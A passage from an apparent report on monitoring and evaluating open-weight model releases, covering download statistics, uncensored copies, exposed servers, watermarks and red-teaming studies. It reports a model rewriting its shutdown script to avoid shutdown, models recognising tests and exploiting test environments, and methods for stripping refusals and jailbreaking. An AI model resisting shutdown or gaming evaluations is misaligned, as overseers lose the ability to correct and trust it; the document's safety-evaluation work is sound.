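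People who run their own AI software often don't update it, so a safer version of the model may not reach them. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find servers running Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models. For each of five security flaws that Ollama's makers had fixed, fewer than 3% of the addresses running an affected version had upgraded by the end of the study. People may replace a model more readily than the program that runs it, but a developer shouldn't assume they will.

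If the developer keeps its hosted service open, publishing the weights can also make that service's logs misleading. People who misuse the model can move to a local copy, where nobody will block them. Logged misuse would then fall, and the developer might mistake this for a fall in misuse overall.

The table lists the sources that remain. The last column is a rough judgement of how soon a developer could learn something from each.

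| Source | What it shows | What it misses | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Interest in the official files | What people do with them, and copies from elsewhere | Next day |
| Modified versions on sharing sites | Public removal of refusals and adaptation to particular tasks | Versions that people keep private | Days |
| Discussion forums | Advice, boasts and requests for tools | Closed groups and languages that nobody monitors | Days to months |
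| Scans for exposed servers | Models on servers left open to the internet | Protected servers, and what users ask | Next day |
| Third-party hosting companies | Requests and accounts on their own services | Use on other services or at home | At once for the host, but the developer depends on the host to pass it on |
| Threat intelligence | Tools and methods in attacks that specialists investigate | Attacks that nobody detects | Weeks to months |
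| Police and victim reports | Harm that people notice and report | Unreported harm, and usually the model | Weeks to years |
| Incident databases | Cases that someone has made public | Cases without publicity | Weeks to months |

### Downloads and modified copies

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers and receives no information from the user's machine. According to its *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain files counts as a download, and by default it counts requests for a small configuration file. A program that requests this file every night would add about 30 downloads a month even if nobody used the model.

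The count can also be far too low, because a company can download a model once and then run a large service from its own copy (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). Lambert and Brand find that downloads and other measures of use show the same broad trends but can rank developers differently. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had 58% of the traffic to leading open models in January. Even on Hugging Face, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between a model's downloads and its likes.

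Better download data exists. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used internal Hugging Face records with repeat downloads removed. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives publishers the time, country, region and scrambled user or network address for each request, which lets them estimate how many different people downloaded a model. But these records cover only the files in the publisher's own account, and many people download copies from other accounts.

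10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately modified to remove refusals, along with 8,164 compressed copies of those models. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site along with its models, but other copies remain in circulation.

An uncensored version of a new model is weak evidence of danger, because hobbyists uncensor harmless models too. The developer can learn more from what people build with uncensored models. On GitHub, a site for sharing code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended them, and classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. A language model classified the applications and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the percentage is uncertain. An application designed for fraud doesn't show that anyone has committed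 fraud with it.

The number of applications began to climb quickly in mid-2025, several months before the number of uncensored models did, so a developer who tracked only the models would have missed the earlier rise. The search left out private files and the Chinese sharing sites ModelScope and Gitee.

Forum posts can reveal intentions that files don't, such as a request for a hacking tool or a complaint that the model keeps failing. But forum monitoring mainly detects less skilled users, as OpenAI acknowledged with GPT-2, and it misses activity in chat apps. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 110 connected to Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model without installing anything.

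### Exposed servers and hosting companies

Internet scans can find models that people have installed. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who finds a server left open to the internet can get a list of its models. Xu and colleagues found such servers at 152,137 addresses over the year, but only 16,059 were active on the last day, and about a quarter appeared on only one day. Machines can change address, so the yearly total probably overstates the number of machines.

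A similar project, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 servers over 293 days. At least 201 of them, about 0.1%, gave the model standard instructions to drop its safety limits. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read only the instructions that servers disclosed.

Neither project could see what people asked the models. The scans mainly reached people who had left a server open, often by mistake, which careful criminals are less likely to do. Xu and colleagues could not see servers behind firewalls or logins, on non-standard ports, or on IPv6 addresses. Even when a scan finds the developer's model, the person misusing it may not own the server. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can run their work on exposed machines at the owner's expense.

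A developer could run decoy servers with its own model and record what strangers ask. GreyNoise, a security company, has used sensors of this kind to observe attacks on AI servers, as Xu and colleagues note. A decoy would attract people looking for unmonitored access, whom the developer rarely gets to observe. The decoy should give useless answers so that the developer doesn't help the attackers it wants to study.

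Companies that host open models for paying customers can log as much as the original developer could. In its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI asks these companies to monitor use and enforce their terms, but accepts that nobody may be able to monitor local copies. Some hosts are unlikely to cooperate. Venice.ai, for example, sells access to uncensored models and commissioned one of its own, according to 10a Labs. It may not share the developer's view of which requests are misuse.

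### Watermarks and model ancestry

A watermark can show a developer that a suspicious text came from its model, even if the user doesn't disclose it. Hosted services can add a watermark by slightly changing how the model chooses its words. Anyone who has the weights can skip that step, so an open-weight developer has to build the watermark into the weights. In 2024, Partnership on AI considered this technically infeasible for language models, but researchers have since made several methods work, at least on unmodified models.

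Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the model's last layer, which gives each possible next token a score. Their change slightly raises the scores of a secret set of tokens, and the set varies with the meaning of the preceding text. To test a passage of T tokens, the developer calculates

LLR = (1/T) × Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

where the two probabilities are those that the marked and original models give to each token in the passage. If the marked model gives every token a probability 10% higher than the original does, the score is about 0.1. A high score suggests that the marked model wrote the passage. With the cutoff set so that 1% of unmarked texts trigger a false alarm, the method detects at least 99% of marked ones.

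The developer has to add the watermark before the first download and keep the unmarked weights private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the watermark.

People often change weights after downloading them, which can weaken the watermark. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested watermarks against quantization, pruning (removing some of the weights), merging with another model, and fine-tuning. Most watermarks survived some of these changes, but none survived all of them. *MarkTune* (2025) gives figures for a newer method, also at a 1% false-alarm rate.

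| Change to the model | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 75% |
| Pruning 20% of the weights | 84% |
| Merging | 58% |

The merging test follows Gloaguen and colleagues' procedure, which mixes the marked weights with the unmarked original. Outsiders wouldn't normally have the original, so ordinary merges may do less damage. The quantization result may be too optimistic because the test used 8 bits. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the quantized formats on exposed servers used 4 bits, which discards more detail.

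*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) shows that developers can train a watermark to withstand merging, and Bakshi and colleagues report that theirs resists fine-tuning better than earlier ones. Someone determined to remove a watermark could still combine several changes to the model or train a new model on the watermarked model's output.

Other watermarks identify the weights rather than the text. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% detection after 10% pruning and includes a version for multiple users. A developer could use such a method to put a different mark in each vetted recipient's copy, but two recipients could compare their copies to see where the weights differ, which might help them remove both marks. After public release, everyone downloads the same file, so a mark can show only that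 a copy came from the public version and not from an earlier leak.

Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry without a watermark, by comparing its weights with another model's and testing whether the two were trained independently. Casper and colleagues note that one comparison takes little computing, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer looking only for descendants of its own model needs one comparison for each suspected model. These methods have trouble with merged models and with models trained on another model's output. Most also need the suspected model's weights, which a criminal running a private copy won't supply.

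Few developers appear to use any of these techniques. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports on leading open-weight models, though some developers may have used them without reporting it.

### Tracing harm to a model

A large share of a watermark test's matches can be false when few of the texts tested came from the marked model. Suppose investigators test 10,000 phishing emails, of which the developer's model wrote 100. If the test detects the mark in 75% of those and has a 1% false alarm rate, it flags 75 of the model's emails and 99 others, so fewer than half of the flagged emails came from the model.

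Investigators can be more confident about a whole campaign than about a single email. If 15 of 20 emails from one sender test positive for the mark, a 1% false alarm rate can't plausibly explain it. But Bakshi and colleagues caution that normal scores for unmarked text depend on who or what wrote it. Investigators would first have to check that a rival model's emails don't score just as high.

After a break-in, investigators may have no model-written text to test. The network traffic and altered files that the victim sees may look the same whichever model planned the attack. To identify the model, investigators may need a seized computer, a host's logs, or attack software with the model's name in its settings.

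National totals are even harder to connect to a model. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026 (about 52 a day), up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than seven a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI may well have contributed to many of the breaches, but the count covers every kind of unauthorised access and isn't broken down by model, so a developer that had published weights in September couldn't tell from it whether its model was involved.

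Britain's NCSC gave a more specific warning in November that mentioned cheap open models, but many developers publish those, and attackers were also using hosted ones. The warning gives an open-weight developer good reason to ask investigators whether they have found its model, but it doesn't show whether they have. Dates can sometimes rule a model out, since weights that nobody could obtain before November can't have caused a rise in October.

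A developer can still use figures like these to decide when to investigate, treating them as risk indicators like those the NTIA proposed. According to its *Recommendations*, an indicator can be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its environment, or social, such as how widely people have adopted a system or whether they can get the physical materials for a weapon.

The NTIA stresses leading indicators, which give warning before open models acquire a capability, because it may be impossible to remove the capability afterwards. One such indicator is the capabilities of closed models. The agency also wants officials to measure how long open models take to match closed ones, which it calls the "policymaking runway". If the runway is eight months and a closed model makes a new kind of misuse possible today, everyone has about eight months to prepare before open models allow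 it too.

The table applies this to the hospital example, with invented numbers.

| Indicator | Usual level | Level that triggers action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital break-ins reported by security partners | 4 a month | 9 in a month | Ask investigators which models appear in the attackers' software |
| Public hacking tools that name the model and target hospitals | None | 1 | Postpone the next release and test the tool |
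| Hosted accounts closed for attempting such break-ins | 5 a month | 15 in a month | Test whether the attempts would work without filters |

If break-ins happen independently at an average of four a month, nine or more would occur by chance in about 2% of months. The first indicator would therefore cause few false alarms, but it would miss a small rise.

### What a count of zero can show

When a search finds no misuse, the developer can use the statistical rule of three to calculate how common misuse might still be. If each observation has a probability r of being misuse, the chance of finding none in n independent observations is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for r of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

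Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from a hosted model and find no misuse. The 95% upper limit on the misuse rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the service handles ten million conversations, as many as 10,000 of them could involve misuse.

This assumes that the reviewers recognise misuse whenever they read it. If they recognise only 20% of cases, the limit rises to 3/(0.2 × 3,000), or 0.5%. It also assumes that the conversations are independent. If all 3,000 came from 100 people who each behaved much the same way every time, the number of observations is closer to 100 and the limit is about 3%.

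The limit applies only to the population the reviewers sampled, so a sample of hosted conversations can't set a limit for people who run the weights at home. For local use there is usually no n to put in the formula. Three million downloads in a month with no reported misuse wouldn't put the rate below one in a million, because nobody observed what people did with their copies.

### What to fund before release

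A developer should start monitoring well before publication so that it knows how many incidents are normal. In November 2025, a new tool called Heretic let people remove a model's refusals with a single command. The number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338, according to 10a Labs. A developer who published weights that month and only then began counting might have blamed its own model for a rise across the whole field. It would have avoided that mistake if it had already counted for several months, covering both its own models and its rivals'.

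10a Labs used 43 main search terms and 12 that depended on context, including Chinese and Japanese ones. A developer should add its model's nicknames, common abbreviations and the names of popular modified versions. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so a search for a broad term can miss most of the matches. About 30% of the results 10a Labs found were irrelevant, and a developer has to pay people to read through them all.

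People who discover misuse need somewhere to report it. Partnership on AI recommends secure reporting channels for outsiders and protection for employees who raise concerns, but notes that these channels work only if people know about them and are willing to use them. In the hospital example, the developer could give a named contact to hospital security teams and the companies that investigate break-ins before release. It should also fund someone to answer in the languages those teams use.

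Hosting companies may be reluctant to share information after an incident, when they fear blame, so the developer should reach agreements with them beforehand. An agreement could require each host to report serious cases within three days, and to send monthly totals of the accounts it closed and the conversations it reviewed. Without the number of conversations reviewed, the developer can't tell whether a host that reported no cases looked carefully or didn't look at all.

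The developer can then measure how much its monitors catch by planting harmless test cases. Suppose colleagues secretly plant ten forum posts in English, ten in other languages, and ten modified models under names that don't mention the original. The monitors find nine, three and none, respectively. That is 12 out of 30, or 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%.

The separate results are more useful than the total, because real offenders may favour the places that the monitors search badly. Although the monitors found none of the ten renamed models, their true detection rate for such models could still be as high as 26%. This figure comes from the exact calculation, since the rule of three is only approximate with so few cases.

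In the earlier illustrative detection chain, replacing the guess of 28% for the last two steps with this 40% would raise the chance of hearing about a given group from 6.7% to 9.6%. Even perfect monitors would raise it only to 24%, the chance that the group tries, succeeds and leaves a trace.

The people planting the cases should warn the websites' staff, record how long each discovery takes, and remove the cases afterwards. They shouldn't send invented crimes to the police or to public incident databases, where people would waste time on them or count them as real.

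### Privacy objections

Many people run a model locally because they don't want an AI company to see their data. A hospital may be working with patient records, or a journalist may be protecting a source. These users could reasonably object if the developer tried to monitor them anyway. Software that secretly reported their requests would betray them and produce poor evidence, since anyone planning a crime could remove it.

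The developer can do most of the monitoring described here without identifying anyone. To decide on the next release, it needs to know whether misuse is happening and how often, and it can usually leave it to the police to find out who is responsible. Xu and colleagues, for example, asked each server only for its list of models and its software version, sent no prompts, and published totals without individual addresses.

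Scrambled identifiers in download records can sometimes be traced back to internet addresses, although Hugging Face describes its own as non-reversible. The older internet address system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer could scramble every one and look for a match unless the method includes a secret key. A developer who buys such records should ask whether the method uses a key, restrict who can read the records, and delete them once it has the totals.

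A watermark unique to one recipient's copy of a model could expose the author of an anonymous text, while a watermark shared by every copy reveals little about who wrote it. Developers should therefore use individual watermarks only for vetted recipients who have agreed to them.

Agreements with hosts can protect customers' privacy by limiting routine reports to totals, but this makes some misuse harder to find. If a group spreads suspicious requests across five hosts, each host may see too few to report, and the developer can't tell from the totals that the requests came from the same people.

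## Commissioning adversarial studies between stages

In the earlier illustrative chain, even perfect monitoring gave only a 24% chance of learning about a given group's misuse, partly because the group might never attempt it during the stage. Instead of waiting for an attempt, a developer can commission an adversarial study, in which skilled people try to get the harmful result under controlled conditions.

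An adversarial study shows what people could do with a model, beyond what monitoring shows they have done. Its date and number of attempts are also known, which is rarely true when monitoring downloaded weights. If testers make 60 independent attempts to break into a simulated hospital network and all of them fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on their success rate at 3/60, or 5%. At a 5% success rate, an attacker would still be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts.

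A single success proves that the attack is possible under the study's conditions, but it doesn't show how many people would attempt it, because the testers were paid to try. For example, testers might succeed in 30% of attempts both at a fraud that thousands of people would happily commit and at an act of sabotage that almost nobody would. Monitoring can show whether people are trying, but if nobody is, the developer can't tell whether they lack the ability or the interest.

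### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as virology or network security look for harmful uses of a model. The developer sets a goal, a time limit and a definition of success, and the specialists choose their own methods.

Thinking Machines divided this work among the four outside organisations that tested Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested how the model responded to vulnerable users, such as children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities involving weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for sabotage, hidden goals and signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The division makes sense because someone who can judge advice about self-harm usually can't judge a software exploit. But only FAR.AI covered weapons and cyberattacks, so the other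 three were unlikely to catch a danger it missed in those areas.

The company's own staff tested what the models knew about dangerous subjects and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They also paired harmful requests with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Without the look-alikes, a model that refuses everything alarming would seem perfectly safe. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models, but the company's post gives no scores, so a reviewer can't tell how close the results were.

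To measure marginal risk, a red team needs to compare the new model with the best model that anyone can already download. Suppose testers break into a simulated hospital network in six of 20 attempts with the new model. If they succeed in five of 20 with the downloadable model, the test gives little sign that release would add much risk, though a test with so few attempts could miss a moderate increase. If they never succeed with the downloadable model, release would probably add a good deal of risk. Different testers should use each model, or the same testers should use both in random order, because people get better at breaking into a network the longer they work on it.

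### Testing without the provider's safeguards

The developer can switch off its hosted service's filters, which people who download the weights won't have, and repeat its tests to see how much the filters were blocking.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, used this design. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tested the model with and without the added safeguards. The assessment covered five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control (behaviour that could let a model escape human direction). It found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five.

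The safeguards made a large difference to some behaviours. When the model faced shutdown in tests, it rewrote the shutdown script to prevent this in 40% of relevant cases without the safeguards and in 12% with them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down. Misuse monitoring would be unlikely to reveal this behaviour, because it can occur without any user intending it.

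A reviewer should ask how many cases any percentage like these is based on. Four cases in ten and 40 in 100 both give 40%, but the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 74% for the smaller sample and 30% to 50% for the larger one.

Concordia AI also attacked the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safety training, and adapted them as it went. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The safeguards improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points and helped most with biological risks. A developer who judged the model by testing the service with safeguards would therefore be most misled about biological risks, where a mistake could do great harm.

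Concordia AI's testers could only send requests and read the answers. Their results without safeguards show roughly what someone would get by downloading the model and using it unmodified, so they underestimate what an attacker could get by modifying it. Testing without safeguards is still a sensible minimum, and DeepSeek's December policy requires it before any open-weight release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

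### Worst-case fine-tuning

In worst-case fine-tuning, evaluators train the model further to estimate the most a hostile user could get from the weights. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

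The researchers trained one version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused, then trained others to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking. On a test of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while a fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released model would have learned that its refusals worked, but not how capable it was without them.

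On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3, the company's closed model, on one test and below it on the others. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

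Fine-tuning improved hacking ability much less. Training the model on 264 hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles by no more than the margin of error. The model also failed every attempt to work through a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Better agent software could correct some of those habits, so a developer should be cautious about relying on the result for long.

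OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so it underestimated their maximum capabilities. The comparison therefore overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, which is safer than understating it. A developer that fine-tuned its rivals' models but not its own would make the opposite error.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either area. For biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices enough real help to create a known biological threat.

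The fine-tuning study of Inkling described earlier was narrower, because Thinking Machines removed the models' refusals but does not report training them further in biology or hacking. The study is good evidence about what happens when someone removes the refusals, but weaker evidence about an attacker who also has specialist data and a large budget. Reviewers should check which of these scenarios a developer means by "worst case".

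### Randomised trials with novices

A model can score well on biology questions without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. To measure the help directly, researchers can randomly assign some people to use a model and others to work without it, then compare how many succeed. Researchers often call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

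*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

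Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters. The trial gives no evidence that models helped people finish the tasks, but it doesn't rule out substantial help.

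Partial progress was more informative. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Of these people, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without models, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

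Results were very different for tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A developer can use the cheaper computer trials to see whether novices get good information, but still needs laboratory trials to see whether they can act on it.

### How many people a trial needs

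Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size, so it is the detection probability to use in the earlier formula for a null result.

Suppose a trial has 40 people in each arm, and the true success rate without the model is 10%. If four people in that arm succeed, at least 11 must succeed with the model for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level under a standard test. A model that raises the true success rate to 40% would produce about 16 successes, which is enough. A model that doubles the rate to 20% would produce only about eight, so the trial would usually not detect the effect.

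The table gives the power of a two-sided test at that level, starting from 10% success without the model.

| True success rate with the model | 40 people per arm | 100 per arm | 200 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 51% | 80% |
| 30% | 61% | 95% | over 99% |
| 40% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the earlier example, the developer starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous and will release it if this falls below 10%. If "dangerous" means raising novices' success from 10% to 40%, a null result with 40 people per arm lowers the probability to below 3%. If it means raising success only to 20%, the same result lowers the probability to about 16%. To detect this smaller effect with the 56% probability that the example requires, the developer would need roughly 115 people per arm.

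Trials lose further statistical power when few participants succeed. Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, which required about 75 people per arm. So few people finished that, by their later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Most trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists others with 8, 10, 30 and 57 participants. In a trial of eight people, a finding of "no significant uplift" is very weak evidence against uplift unless the expected effect was enormous.

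Before recruiting anyone, the developer should therefore set the smallest effect that would change its release decision. If 5% of participants succeed without the model, a trial needs about 65 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a fivefold rise, but about 2,000 per arm for a 1.5-fold rise. Experts can help choose the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future fivefold result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

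If the developer can't afford enough participants, it can run a short pilot and adjust the task so that more people succeed without help, or it can decide in advance to measure intermediate steps as outcomes. Measuring intermediate steps seems better, because an easier task may no longer resemble the harm.

### Whether anyone would notice the result

Some harms depend on people not noticing that text or images came from a model. A developer can test whether people notice by mixing the model's output with similar material made by people and asking participants which is which. The developer has to count mistakes on both the model's material and the human material. Readers who label 70% of the model's messages as machine-made can barely tell the two apart if they also label 60% of human-written messages that way.

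Such a study measures something different from the Cornell test of GPT-2, in which readers judged how credible the stories were. Readers can find a story credible without considering who wrote it, or even after recognising that a machine did.

A manipulation study measures whether people notice when a model is trying to manipulate them. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model was less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor because its attempts were easier to spot.

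To study cyberattacks, the developer can let testers attack a network while a security team defends it without knowing when the attacks will come. This would show whether an attack that works in private would also work against defenders. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts unnoticed. On a hospital's live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably set off alarms.

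### Why a failed attack can mislead

Testers may fail because they haven't drawn out everything the model can do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their software tools basic, and their hacking data without examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The name "worst-case fine-tuning" is therefore partly misleading, because the method shows only the worst that one team managed to produce.

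Developers can reduce this problem by giving part of the budget to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's methods. If the second team gets much further, the first result was a poor estimate of the limit. Developers can also give each team the positive control described earlier.

Unrealistic tasks can bias the result in either direction. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials or set anything up, which made their work easier than a real attempt. But participants could work only in four-hour sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help, which made it harder. For the same reason, a puzzle score doesn't measure success in attacking a hospital. The developer should list the differences between the study and the real task before it sees the results.

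Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Concordia AI saw this often in its tests of shutdown resistance and urged caution in interpreting them. A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, or it may behave worse, as if the test were a game, so the 40% figure could be too high or too low. One remedy is to build test cases from real tasks recorded during a hosted stage, with private details removed, so that they look more like ordinary use.

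Some models find shortcuts that can inflate their scores. Concordia AI noticed that models tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the testing environment. OpenAI's researchers blocked websites containing solutions to their hacking puzzles to prevent such shortcuts. Evaluators need to read a sample of the transcripts, including those from successful attempts, because the score doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

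### What the sponsor can influence

The developer usually pays for the study and controls access to the model, so it can influence the result without falsifying data. It might choose easy tasks, allow too little time, or publish only the reassuring parts.

OpenAI asked outsiders, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its plans for fine-tuning gpt-oss. According to METR (2025), the assignment was deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including two of the six that called for additional evaluations.

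The review still improved the study. One recommendation was to recheck the test on laboratory protocols. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. METR was less satisfied with the criteria for calling a model dangerous. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, so outsiders couldn't tell which result would have counted as High. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its text. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

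CFG, a European think tank, criticises OpenAI for making the release decision without external oversight. OpenAI got outside advice, but no outsider had the power to stop the release.

Concordia AI had better terms in some respects. It designed and interpreted the tests itself, agreed a fee in advance that didn't depend on the outcome, and gave DeepSeek no right to revise or veto the findings. It published the unflattering 40% figure, which is some evidence that these terms worked. But DeepSeek still chose whom to hire, and an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to be gentle even with a good contract.

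The laboratory trial handled its funders differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. They gave advice on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants began work, which makes it harder to choose the most convenient outcome afterwards.

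### How quickly results go out of date

A study covers particular models, tools and users at a particular time. One of the laboratory trial's organisers notes in an account of it (METR, 2026) that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given them wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Some of the difficulty that seemed to come from participants' lack of practical skill therefore came from the models' bad advice, and a new trial might well find a larger effect.

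Comparisons with other models can go out of date even sooner. SecureBio's tests left out two of the open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. CFG objects that the baseline of existing models keeps changing. Because small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

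METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide, but acknowledges that this schedule suits only releases a developer can reverse. An open-weight developer needs the trial results before publishing the weights, and should rerun at least the quick tests if a new tool or a much better fine-tuning method appears before then.

### Choosing a study and redirecting the monitors

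The developer should choose the study that could change its estimate of the harm named in the release decision. The table also shows how monitors could use a worrying result.

| What the developer needs to know | Study | What monitors should do after a worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether specialists can get the harmful result | Expert red-teaming | Look for the tools and steps that worked |
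| How much the hosted filters hold back | Testing without safeguards | Stop treating low misuse on the hosted service as evidence about downloads |
| What a well-funded attacker could make of the weights | Worst-case fine-tuning | Search sharing sites for versions trained on similar data |
| Whether the model helps people without training | Randomised trial | Watch beginners' forums and ask investigators about unskilled offenders |
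| Whether victims or defenders would notice | Detection study | Rely less on victims' reports if people miss most cases |

Suppose the hospital developer has been counting forum posts that mention its model. It commissions a red team to attack the simulated network with a fine-tuned version, and the testers get in on 14 of 20 attempts, usually through an old remote-access program. In 12 of those 14, they fail to get from the office computers to the patient records. The developer should ask hospital security teams to report attacks on that program, even unsuccessful ones, because most real attackers would probably get no further than the testers did. It should also watch for any new tool that helps people get from office computers to patient records, since that could make a mostly harmless model dangerous.

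Monitoring can guide the next study in the same way. If the developer sees in the hosted service's logs that people keep asking the model to attack hospital scheduling software, a task the red team never tested, it should add that task before spending more money repeating the old ones.

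## Setting the length of each pause

After choosing its monitors and studies, a developer has to decide how long to run them. Solaiman observes that staged releases have no standard time frame, and that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The right length for a pause depends on how long misuse takes to become visible, so a pause long enough for one harm may be far too short for another.

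### The parts of the delay

Before a developer can learn of misuse, someone has to obtain the model, adapt it, develop a harmful use, and carry it out. Then someone has to discover the harm and report it where the developer will see it.

Obtaining the model can take minutes or months. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. Few people own such hardware, but the hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support for K3 on the day its weights came out (李, 2026, *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*), so anyone willing to let a host see their requests could start almost at once. Running K3 privately was harder, although QuantTrio has since released a compressed version,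 *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, that runs on a single server with eight processors.

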